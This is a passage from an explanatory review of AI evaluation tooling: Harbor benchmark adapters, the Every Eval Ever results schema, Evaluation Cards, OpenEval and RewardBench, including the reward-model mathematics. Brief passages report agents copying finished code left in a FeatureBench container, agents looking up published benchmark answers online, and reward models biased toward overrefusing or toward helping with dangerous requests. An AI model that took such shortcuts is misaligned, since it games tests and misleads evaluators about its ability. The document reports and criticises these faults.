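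One published row cannot satisfy the overlap rule. On SWE-bench Verified, another programming benchmark, the agent scored 56.3% on the official leaderboard and 54.5 ± 0.7% over three Harbor runs. The highest of three runs can be at most two standard errors above their mean, so it must be below 56.1%, even allowing for rounding. Shi and colleagues apply a looser standard, that the means agree "within a margin consistent with their standard errors", and count the experiment as complete. The 1.8-point gap, though small, is larger than many of the differences people use to rank models.

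### Equal averages, different tasks

A perfect match can also be uninformative. The parity experiment for SWE-smith, another set of programming tasks, used Claude 3 Haiku, an old and weak model. It solved none of 100 tasks in either the original benchmark or the Harbor version, so the scores would also have matched if the adapter had made every task impossible.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks on the original benchmark. If the adapter breaks ten of those 50 and accidentally reveals the answers to ten that the agent had failed, the agent still scores 50%. Harbor's guide describes a good way to find this problem, which is to list the tasks solved in only one version and check whether the same tasks differ in every run. But contributors have to do this only when the overall scores don't match, so they wouldn't have to do it here.

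Harbor's adapter for MMAU, a test of understanding speech, sounds and music, shows that an adapter can match the original benchmark's score and still lose essential information. It uses another model to turn each recording into text and gives the agent only the text. In the parity experiment, the original and Harbor versions both produced scores of 56.6% over three runs of 1,000 tasks. Human reviewers later found that agents could not answer questions about a speaker's emotion or identity because the transcript did not contain that information. The experiment used a text-only agent for both versions, so both probably had the same limitation.

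### Eight models on 54 benchmarks

Shi and colleagues used the adapters to test eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They ran each model in two scaffolds, which they call harnesses. One was Terminus-2, which works with any model through a text terminal. The other was the model developer's own scaffold: Codex for OpenAI, Claude Code for Anthropic and Gemini CLI for Google. With three trials per task, the study took about 300,000 runs and cost over $300,000.

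To separate the influence of the model from that of the scaffold, they fitted this equation to the scores:

score = baseline + model effect + scaffold effect + benchmark effect + error

The benchmark effect accounts for some tests being harder than others. The model effects run from −0.216 for GPT-5-nano to +0.235 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a range of 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scaffold effects run from −0.042 for Terminus-2 to +0.045 for Codex, a range of 0.087. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model matters about five times as much as the scaffold.

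That ratio depends heavily on which models are in the study. Without GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, the range of the model effects falls to 0.237. The effects for the three developers' strongest models in the study were 0.235 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.179 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.129 for GPT-5.4. Their range is 0.106, hardly more than that of the scaffold effects. The scaffold therefore matters little when choosing between a tiny model and a leading one, but it could easily change the order of the leading models.

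The equation also assumes that a scaffold adds the same amount for every model on every benchmark. Some of the individual scores are far from that pattern:

| Benchmark | Model | Terminus-2 (%) | Codex (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchCodeBench (code from research papers) | GPT-5.4 | 0.6 | 86.6 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | GPT-5.4 | 46.9 | 58.2 |
| SciCode | GPT-5-nano | 21.7 | 0.4 |
| StrongReject (refusing harmful requests) | GPT-5.4 | 95.9 | 94.9 |

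On SciCode, GPT-5.4 did better with Codex, but GPT-5-nano almost completely failed with it. On ResearchCodeBench, all three OpenAI models scored below 1% with Terminus-2, while even GPT-5-nano reached 42.1% with Codex. This looks like a fault in how that benchmark and Terminus-2 work together. The parity experiment for ResearchCodeBench produced closely matching scores of 41.0% and 40.7%, but it could not have revealed such a fault because it used Codex.

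### Broken tasks among the hardest

A task that no agent solves may be very hard, or it may be broken. Shi and colleagues had to distinguish the two when they built Harbor-Index, a small benchmark of difficult tasks. They started with 1,311 tasks that three leading models had solved in at most 6 of 18 attempts. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge, read the instructions, the tests and records of the agents' work, and passed 307 tasks. Fourteen human reviewers then examined those 307 tasks. After more selection and repair, 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks remained.

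The reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. Some SWE-bench Pro tests required specific log messages that were not in the instructions. The grading for one question in AA-LCR, a test of reading long documents, accepted "0.304" but not "30.4 percentage points". For other AA-LCR questions, the official answer was wrong, and all 16 combinations of model and scaffold had independently given the same correct answer. Other faults made tasks too easy. Harbor's announcement of the index describes a FeatureBench container that held the finished code, which stronger models copied instead of writing their own.

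The one-third figure does not show how many benchmark tasks are broken in general, because the difficulty filter concentrated broken tasks and the judge then removed many of them before the reviewers began. People also disagree about what counts as broken. In a separate exercise, two groups of annotators labelled the same 182 failed runs. One group found 16 cases in which the tests required something missing from the instruction, and the other found 34. Cohen's κ for this label was only 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

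GAIA2 puts an agent in a simulated world of apps, and some of its scoring waits for events that the simulation should produce as the agent acts. A fault in Harbor's adapter kept the simulation from moving forward, so the events never came. In one run, Claude Code took 270 steps over 36 hours and received only empty lists of notifications. All four GAIA2 tasks that reached the human reviewers had this fault.

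The adapter had passed both of its main checks, with all 800 reference solutions succeeding and parity scores of 6.0% on both sides. But the parity experiment used GAIA2's own agent, which connects to the simulation directly, and the fault was in a separate helper program that other agents connect through. The low score also weakened the parity check, since an agent that fails 94% of tasks reveals little about whether those tasks work. Harbor reports that the team repaired the helper program while preparing the index. The GAIA2 scores in the large study probably still include the fault, because the audit started from that study's runs.

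GPT-5.5 with Codex scored highest on the finished index, at 28.0% in the paper and 25.6% in the announcement, a difference of two tasks. In the announcement's task-by-task comparison of scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 13 tasks with Claude Code and 14 with Terminus-2, but only five of them were the same. The similar totals therefore don't show how much the set of solved tasks changed with the scaffold. Some of that difference is luck, since each combination had one attempt per task.

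### Giving tools to a question-answering test

Harbor also converts tests that originally consisted of one question and one reply. The agent can now run code, read files and sometimes search the web before it answers. Shi and colleagues class some of these tests as "non-agentic", meaning that tools would not significantly change what they measure. Their results cast doubt on that label for SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. GPT-5-nano scored 15.8% with Terminus-2 and 76.2% with Codex. The adapter allows internet access and Terminus-2 has no built-in web tools, so Codex most likely looked the answers up. The higher score is some evidence of how well the model searches, but little evidence of what it remembers or whether it admits to not knowing.

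Other tests change in similar ways. In Reasoning Gym, for example, agents write programs to compute the answers, and they score much higher than models that reply directly. Internet access also lets agents cheat, because many benchmarks publish their answers online and an agent can find them from a question's identifier. Harbor's reviewers now require contributors to prevent this before an adapter is accepted.

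Tools do not always help. Gemini models sometimes replaced a correct answer after reading conflicting information online. On MMMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam, GPT-5.4 scored 83.8% with Codex but only 35.6% with Terminus-2, well below the much weaker GPT-5-nano at 58.2%. The low score probably reflects trouble with the scaffold or the answer format rather than a lack of knowledge.

The main argument for converting these tests is that people increasingly use models with tools, so a score without tools may underestimate what a product can do. That is a good reason to run the agentic version, but evaluators should report its scores separately from the original's. They should also leave internet access on if they want to measure how useful a model is, but they have to switch it off to measure what the model remembers.

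Refusal tests need extra care because a failed run can look like a refusal. GPT-5-nano with Codex scored 95.1% on StrongReject but 0.4% on SciCode, and it solved none of the five equation-solving tasks in CodePDE. An agent that breaks down before answering produces nothing harmful, so unless the test script checks for this, it can earn the same reward as an agent that understood the request and refused.

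## Every Eval Ever, a common record for results

Inspect and Harbor standardise how people run tests. Every Eval Ever gives the results one format, whichever software produced them. Batzner and colleagues describe it as a translation layer above the existing harnesses. It combines a schema, a public Hugging Face database that anyone can contribute to, and converters for logs from Inspect, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness.

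### The record, block by block

A record is a JSON file (plain text made of named fields) that describes one run of one model. In the example below, from the public database, Arcadia Impact used Inspect to run Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GAIA, a test that requires assistants to look things up and use tools.

| Block | What it holds | In this record |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and whether the score comes from a run or a publication | Arcadia Impact, a third party; from a run |
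| Model and access route | The exact model, and the online service or local software that ran it | claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219, through Anthropic |
| Generation settings | Temperature, length limit, prompt template, tools | Whatever the converter found in the Inspect log |
| Metric and score | The metric's name, range and direction, and the score | Accuracy from 0 to 1, higher is better; 0.115 |
| Item-level outputs | An optional second file with one line per question | For agents, the messages, tool calls and score on each question |

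Another field records the harness and its version, here Inspect 0.3.87. The source block separates developers' own results from other people's because the two groups have different incentives. The access route matters because the same weights can give different outputs through different providers. Recording the metric's direction helps prevent people from misreading scores, since 0.31 is good on a toxicity test, where lower is better, but poor on many coding tests.

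In the item-level file, each question has a hash, a short code computed from its text and reference answer. If two runs used the same question, the hashes match even when the item numbers don't. Just rewording a prompt can prevent a match.

The GAIA record also shows how a correctly filled-in record can mislead. It belongs to a batch of eleven runs whose scores are all 0, 1/26 or 3/26, so the runs probably used 26 questions. GAIA has more than 400, but the record lists the evaluation only as "GAIA". Anyone who took 0.115 as Claude's score on the whole benchmark would probably be wrong.

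### Blank fields and conflicting scores

The schema requires few fields and leaves temperature optional. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, the project allows blanks to avoid losing valuable data. Many older results lack settings that nobody can now recover, and replacing those results would be expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in the database would cost up to $370,000, excluding the extra cost of agent tests.

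The drawback of this choice is that a nearly empty record can pass validation. The validator checks that the required fields are present and have the right type, but can't check whether a reported temperature is accurate.

When a setting is unknown, contributors are supposed to leave it out or mark it as unknown rather than fill in a likely value. The project's own converter for the *LM Evaluation Harness* departs from this principle by giving any item without a numeric score 0.0 and marking it incorrect. Suppose a model gets 72 of 90 scored items right and ten more have no score. The harness might report 80%, which the converter copies into the main record, but accuracy calculated from the item-level file would be 72%. Inspect avoids this mismatch by leaving out samples that the grader failed to mark.

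The database keeps conflicting results side by side. For example, LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores each have a record that names the harness. Maintainers never edit an accepted record. A correction is a new record linked to the old one, and a withdrawn record stays in the database with a flag and a reason. If a developer complains that a leaderboard used an outdated harness, the maintainers plan to mark the record as disputed and invite the developer to submit another.

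Under this policy, the maintainers don't have to decide which of two valid methods is right, and earlier analyses stay repeatable. But users have to remove duplicates themselves. Someone who averages all the records for a model will give extra weight to any score that several websites have copied.

### One loss, two perplexities

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Adding these up over the text gives the summed loss, L. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it depends on what L is divided by:

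PPL_token = exp(L / N_tokens)

PPL_word = exp(L / N_words)

Researchers often use perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to check how much a model suffers when they compress it. The script that came with GPTQ, a compression method, divides by tokens. The *LM Evaluation Harness* reports perplexity per word and per byte instead. Batzner and colleagues compared the two for two open models, and report that the summed loss was identical in each pair:

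| Model | Per token (GPTQ script) | Per word (harness) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.4687 | 8.7939 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.8605 | 12.2907 |

Suppose compression makes Llama-2-7B slightly worse, and the compressed model scores 5.9 per token. If its developer compared this with the harness's 8.79 for the original, compression would seem to have improved the model.

The two formulas are easy to convert if both counts are known:

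PPL_word = PPL_token^(N_tokens / N_words)

For Llama-2-7B the exponent is ln 8.7939 / ln 5.4687, or about 1.28 tokens per word. This ratio differs between models because each has its own tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. Splitting a text into more tokens spreads the same total loss over more of them, which lowers the perplexity per token. Llama's perplexity is about 50% lower than OPT's per token but only 28% lower per word. The per-word comparison is fairer because both models are scored on the same number of words.

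For OPT-6.7B the exponent is 1.05, which is low for a tokeniser that splits uncommon words into several pieces, so the two programs may differ in more than the divisor.

The schema helps here because the converter keeps the harness's own label, `word_perplexity`, so software can avoid mixing the two kinds of score. Someone entered the GPTQ figures by hand, without a converter, so the correct label depended on that person knowing which formula the script used.

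### Rerunning fourteen HELM benchmarks

Batzner and colleagues also used the format to check old results. They reran three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks and converted both HELM's official results and their own to the format. They matched the items by hash and counted how often the two scores for an item were the same. The comparison worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

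The three failures were all on Entity-Matching, where a model judges whether two product listings describe the same product. Both sides had the same 1,000 item numbers but no prompts in common. HELM draws these items from a table with a fixed random seed, which should give the same sample every time, but a newer version of pandas, the library that builds the table, put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different products. Matching by item number would have compared answers to different questions. The hashes exposed the mismatch, but Batzner and colleagues had to rerun HELM with old and new library versions to find its cause.

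Among the combinations that matched, the largest gap was for Pythia on SyntheticReasoning-Natural, a test of deduction from rules written in plain English. The official completions were empty and scored zero, while the new ones contained text and earned some points. HELM's lower-level files show that Pythia began each answer with a line break and that HELM was set to cut the text at the first line break. The official zero is therefore not evidence about Pythia's ability to reason.

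The two runs also used different software to serve the model. The official run apparently went through the company Together.ai, and the new one used Hugging Face's `transformers` library. The common record didn't show how the official run had served the model, so Batzner and colleagues had to reconstruct this from HELM's files and source code.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. HELM's recipe for this test samples five answers at a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is expected. If a model has probability p of success on an item, two independent runs agree with probability

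p² + (1 − p)²

because either both succeed or both fail. When items vary in difficulty, the average agreement is

p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2 Var(p)

where p̄ is the average probability of success. The last term is there because runs agree more often on very easy and very hard items.

These formulas also show that 92% agreement is weaker evidence of a successful rerun than it sounds. Two runs of a model with a 4% chance of success on every item would agree 92% of the time, almost always because both failed. The procedures also differed slightly, since the official files contain one answer per question and the new ones contain five.

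Some smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia. The records show that the model gave different answers to the same prompts, but nobody had saved enough information to tell whether the cause was the numerical precision, the tokeniser, the version of the weights or something else in the serving software.

### Missing settings

In May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, drawn from 31 formats. The number of distinct models is lower because the database counts some models more than once under different spellings, such as "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet".

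Batzner and colleagues measured how often sources fill in each field, giving every format equal weight:

| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Web address or dataset of the source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum output length | 23% |

The inference platform, the online service that ran the model, is missing or unknown in 98% of rows if every row is instead counted equally. The two figures differ so much because a few sources supply most of the rows. One source, alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, supplies 71% of them.

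The 98% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a model run on someone's own computer has no online platform, and the schema has a different field for local software. About 18% of rows say "unknown", but 81% omit the field, which could mean that the source withheld the information, that the contributor didn't look for it, or that it doesn't apply.

Batzner and colleagues say that the schema's wide coverage makes results from different sources comparable and open to audit. The HELM reruns support the claim about auditing well. Comparing results requires the missing fields, and a researcher who accepted only rows with a known platform would have to discard nearly the whole database. Even full records wouldn't be enough. Naming the harnesses behind the two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B lets a reader see why the scores differ, but it doesn't make them any more comparable.

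Where sources do supply the details, the common format lets readers compare cost as well as accuracy. For CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the database records both. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code scored 77.8% for $87, while another scaffold, CORE-Agent, scored 42.2% for $169. With Opus 4.1, Claude Code was again cheaper but less accurate, scoring 42.2% against CORE-Agent's 51.1%, a tradeoff that accuracy scores alone would not show.

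A common format can also make scores look comparable when they have no common scale. Batzner and colleagues used item-level records to estimate how hard three benchmarks are, with a standard model from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the AI model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. They concluded that the questions in Wordle Arena, a word-guessing game, are generally harder than those in GPQA Diamond. But the prediction depends only on θ − b, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change it. They fitted each benchmark separately, with 46 models on one and 69 on the other, so Wordle Arena could look harder partly because a different set of models attempted it. Using models that took both tests to link the scales would make the comparison firmer, but it would still require assuming that the two tests draw on the same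 ability.

### Evaluation Cards

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) try to make such records easier to interpret. Their website combines results from Every Eval Ever with documentation about benchmarks and models. It places each score in a hierarchy of five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a benchmark, a split (one part of a benchmark) and a metric. For example, it shows that GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on the "advanced-math" split of MATH-500, as part of an index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

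The hierarchy addresses a complaint in the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, which collects feedback on the Every Eval Ever schema. One commenter pointed out that an average such as "Mean win rate" looks exactly like a result on a single benchmark, so the commenter's software had to guess which was which. But the hierarchy can only organize what the source reported, so a record that lists "GAIA" without naming the subset is still ambiguous.

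The website also attaches four kinds of notice to scores, covering missing settings, gaps in documentation, who reported the score, and whether it differs from other reports of the same test. When Reuel and colleagues applied them to about 102,000 results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. Where a developer and an outside party had reported the same result, outside parties had recorded 16.6% of these settings and developers 0.0%.

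Leshem Choshen, one of the leaders of Every Eval Ever, told IBM Research that discrepancies "will come to light" once everything is in one place. Finding a discrepancy requires at least two reports of the same test, but Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Results reported only once may be subject to disagreements of similar size, although the tests that several organisations choose to run are hardly a random sample.

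The figures look better for a larger version of the collection, which has about 135,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of results have an undisclosed setting and puts disagreement between reporters at 21%. These figures are weak evidence that reporting has improved, because the added results could explain the difference and the definitions may also have changed.

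The website never estimates a missing score. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* treats each gap as data and calls silence about a safety benchmark "itself information". That is a sensible warning, but a score may be missing because the developer skipped the test, ran it and kept the result private, or published a result that nobody has added to the collection.

### OpenEval and the single question

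Item-level outputs are optional in Every Eval Ever, but OpenEval's *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation* makes them the basis of its whole collection. Each entry covers one test question and lists models' responses to it, with the settings and scores for each. The collection has over 225,000 questions and 8 million responses from 64 benchmarks, including safety tests such as Do-Not-Answer. This structure makes it easy to look for questions that every strong model gets wrong, since those questions may be broken.

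OpenEval's sample entry comes from WildBench, a test based on real user requests. It records a score of about 0.78 for a response by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, lists GPT-4o as the judge and includes the grading checklist. These details make the entry far more useful than the score alone, but it doesn't specify which of OpenAI's several versions of GPT-4o did the grading.

The same entry lists the response's log-probability as 0.0, beside an empty list of tokens. A log-probability of zero means that the model was 100% certain of every word, so the value is almost surely a placeholder for missing data. Software that calculates average confidence would still count it as certainty. In July 2026, the EvalEval Coalition was still deciding whether Every Eval Ever should use "unknown" for missing numbers as well as missing text.

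### Rewards, judges and probes

Every Eval Ever handles reward models well when they are the models being tested. Its database has about 2,400 results from RewardBench and RewardBench 2, two benchmarks for reward models, and stores them the same way as other test scores.

Every Eval Ever is less suited to recording the rewards that a reward model gives to another model's responses. Version 0.2.0 of the schema required a minimum and a maximum for every continuous metric, but a raw reward often has neither. A contributor could invent limits, such as 0 and 10, but a reward of 4 would then look like four out of ten. Item-level records also have a field for whether the answer is correct. A reward model produces a score instead, so someone would have to choose a cut-off above which an answer counts as correct.

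The record has a separate block for judges, which can hold each judge's identity and temperature, the grading prompt, and the rule for combining the verdicts of several judges. If contributors fill it in, a reader can see that two scores came from different judges or different instructions. The block is optional, and it does not require a dated version of the judge or evidence of how often the judge agrees with people. The Inspect converter fills it in only when the scorer's settings name the grader. By default, Inspect has the tested model grade itself, so the block may be empty in those cases, when readers most need it.

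Probes have no equivalent block. Contributors can record a probe reading's layer, token position, training data and threshold in a free-form field called `additional_details`, but the validator doesn't check its contents. They can report true-positive and false-positive rates as two separate metrics, but nothing ensures that both used the same threshold.

The gap partly follows from how the project chose its fields. Batzner and colleagues included a field if an existing framework or publication already reported it, most contributors considered it necessary, and they expected others to be able to supply it. Most people who test commercial models have no access to activations, so details about probes would probably not meet the last condition.

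The published review of version 0.2.2 suggests that these signals were not a priority. It has 79 open comments and none resolved. Of the 40 comments it prints, none mentions reward models, judges or probes, and most concern names, identifiers and the source of a result. In the most relevant exchange, one commenter asked whether the schema would support systems in which several models work together, and another replied that a more modular version would. A modular schema could give a judge or probe its own record, which many results could cite. For now, one laboratory can write `layer: 20` in the free-form field and another can write `read_from: block_20`, and both records will pass validation even though no software could reliably match them.

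## RewardBench and the comparison of reward models

Every Eval Ever has trouble storing raw rewards because they have no natural minimum or maximum. Benchmarks for reward models avoid this problem by discarding the size of the reward and keeping only the order of the responses. That is enough to rank reward models, but the size matters when developers use them to train other models.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model, called the policy, writes responses, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average score. The policy learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses that the reward model overrates. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) released RewardBench, which they describe as the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models, and used it to test more than 80 of them.

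### Three kinds of score in one table

The main part of RewardBench has 2,985 items in four sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each item has a prompt, a "chosen" response and a worse "rejected" response, often worse for a reason people can check, such as a bug in a program. The reward model scores the two responses separately and is correct if it gives the chosen one the higher score, so random guessing would have an expected accuracy of 50%.

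RewardBench can evaluate any method that can rank two responses. Most of the top entries are classifiers. To build one, developers typically replace the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number, then train the model on pairs of responses that people or other models have compared.

Other entries come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy still implies a reward:

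r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability before DPO training, and β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so it can't be computed in practice. Lambert and colleagues leave it out because it is the same for both responses to a prompt. They still need π_ref, so they can test a DPO model only if the model it started from is available.

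The comparison can also include judges. In *RewardBench 2*, the successor benchmark, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) asked each judge either to pick the best response or to rate every response from 1 to 10.

| Source of the score | Invented example | Meaning before ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | −3.2 | A position on a learned scale with no fixed zero |
| DPO model | 0.4 | β times the log of how much more likely training made the response |
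| Judge | 8 | A rating under written instructions, often the same for several responses |

The best open model in the 2024 results was ArmoRM, a classifier, with 89.0%. The DPO model Tulu 2 70B scored 76.1%, and the judge Prometheus 8x7B scored 75.3%. The last two scores are not directly comparable, because Tulu 2's includes a fifth section for which Prometheus has no result. That section consists of older preference tests, counts at half weight, and lowered Tulu 2's score, since it got only 52.8% there. On the four sections that both completed, Tulu 2 leads by nearly four points.

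Averages also hide opposite faults in the safety section:

| Reward model | Scores a refusal higher on dangerous requests (%) | Scores an answer higher on harmless requests with alarming words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0 | 87.2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 41.6 |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0 | 94.8 |

A policy trained on Qwen's rewards would probably refuse too often, and one trained on UltraRM's would probably help with dangerous requests.

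### What preference data cannot determine

Classifier reward models usually learn from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two rewards into the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Suppose someone adds a constant c(x) to the rewards of all responses to prompt x. Since exp(r + c) = exp(c) × exp(r), every term in the fraction gains the same factor exp(c(x)), which cancels. Only the difference between the rewards is left:

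P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Rewards of 3 and 2 therefore predict a 73% preference for the first response, and so do rewards of 103 and 102. The constant can differ for every prompt, and no amount of preference data of this kind can determine it. A response that scores 5 is not necessarily better than one that scores 2 if the scores are for different prompts or come from different reward models. Lambert and colleagues plotted the scores of several classifiers and found that the size and distribution of the scores differed widely between classifiers, with few distributions centred on zero.

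Score differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful. If the Bradley-Terry model fits well, a margin of 1 means that about 73% of comparisons would favour the better response, and a margin of 10 means nearly all would, but RewardBench counts either margin as one win.

Researchers in reinforcement learning had already studied which changes to a reward are harmless. Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a positive scale factor or by potential shaping. Shaping adds a term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

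r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, Φ gives each state a value, and γ is a discount on later rewards. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) explains that these terms cancel over a whole episode, except for one that depends on the starting state. The policy has no influence on the starting state, so shaping never changes which policy is better. For a chatbot that answers one prompt, the starting state is the prompt, so the remaining term is a constant that depends on the prompt, like c(x).

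Gleave and colleagues define EPIC, a distance between reward functions. It converts each function to a standard form that removes shaping, then computes the correlation between the two, which is unaffected by shift and scale. EPIC compares more than the order of two responses, but *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that the conversion evaluates learned rewards on inputs unlike their training data, where their values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that, for any distance of this type, a small value does not guarantee that a policy trained on one reward will perform nearly optimally on the other.

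### A margin of 1 and a margin of 10

Suppose reward model A scores two responses 3 and 2, and reward model B scores them 12 and 2. If the first response is the right one, RewardBench counts a win for both models.

The two are also interchangeable in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N responses and the user receives the one with the highest reward. Both would select the same response, regardless of the size of the margin.

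Training is different. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the policy that best balances reward against this penalty:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Solving this equation for r gives the implicit DPO reward above. Dividing the formula for y₁ by the formula for y₂ shows what the margin does:

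π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] × exp([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β)

A prompt-dependent constant cancels here too, but the size of the margin does not. If β is 1 and these are the only two possible responses, the better response ends up with these probabilities:

| Probability before training | After training with A (margin 1) | After training with B (margin 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 99.995% |
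| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |

After training with reward model B, the policy almost always gives a response that the starting model almost never gave. If both reward models ranked this pair incorrectly, training with B would do far more damage.

Raising β to 10 for B would produce the same policy as A with a β of 1. A published β therefore means little unless readers also know the scale of the rewards. Gleave and colleagues can ignore a positive scale factor because it never changes how policies rank by reward alone, but when the objective also includes a fixed penalty, the scale determines how much the policy changes.

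The formula describes the end point of training, but real runs normally stop earlier. Malik and colleagues used a β of 0.05. At that value, a margin of 1 would multiply the odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, if training reached the end point.

### Four responses instead of two

Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 items have one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25% on these. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from chatbot users, so reward models are less likely to have seen them in training.

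| Domain | Prompts | What the correct response does |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the right answer |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that the model should not fulfil |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked and not a similar one |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers |

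The final score weights the six domains equally, so one Ties question counts almost five times as much as one Focus question.

The Ties domain does use margins. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow and has seven correct answers. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest correct score and the highest wrong score should exceed the spread among the correct ones. If "red" gets 5.0, "green" 4.2 and "brown" 2.0, the gap is 2.2 and the spread is 0.8, so the reward model passes. Multiplying all rewards by ten or adding a constant would not change the result, so the test is fair to reward models with different scales.

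The safety domain is narrower than that of the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues describe each item as combining one response that declines with three that comply, so a reward model that always scored refusals higher would do very well. The 250 harmless requests in the original RewardBench would have revealed this bias.

Judges that rate responses from 1 to 10 often give several responses the same rating. If the correct response ties for first place with one other, the judge gets half a point, and in a four-way tie it gets a quarter. A judge that gave every response a 7 would score 25%, the same as guessing. Malik and colleagues test each judge by having it rate the responses and by having it pick the best one, and they report the higher score. This allows for the lack of an agreed way to prompt judges, but it also gives each judge two chances at a high score when a classifier gets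 only one.

### From benchmark score to trained model

Malik and colleagues checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice. To test best-of-N selection, they generated 16 responses to each question from seven other tests, covering areas such as maths, coding and factual knowledge, and used each of 113 reward models to select among them. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the accuracy of its selections was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

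That is good evidence that the benchmark separates strong reward models from weak ones, but weaker evidence that it separates the strong ones from each other. Malik and colleagues published both scores for each of 17 of their own reward models. The correlation is 0.92 across all 17, but 0.66 without the three weakest. They also chose a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the responses, because stronger models got so many questions right that the choice of reward model made little difference.

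They then used the same 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1% on nine tests before training. Six of the runs show the pattern (scores in per cent):

| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
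| Tulu 3 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Policy performance levelled off early as reward models' benchmark scores rose. Nine reward models that shared the policy's lineage and training prompts scored between 49.8% and 68.7% on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5% and 60.7%. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which may have narrowed the differences further.

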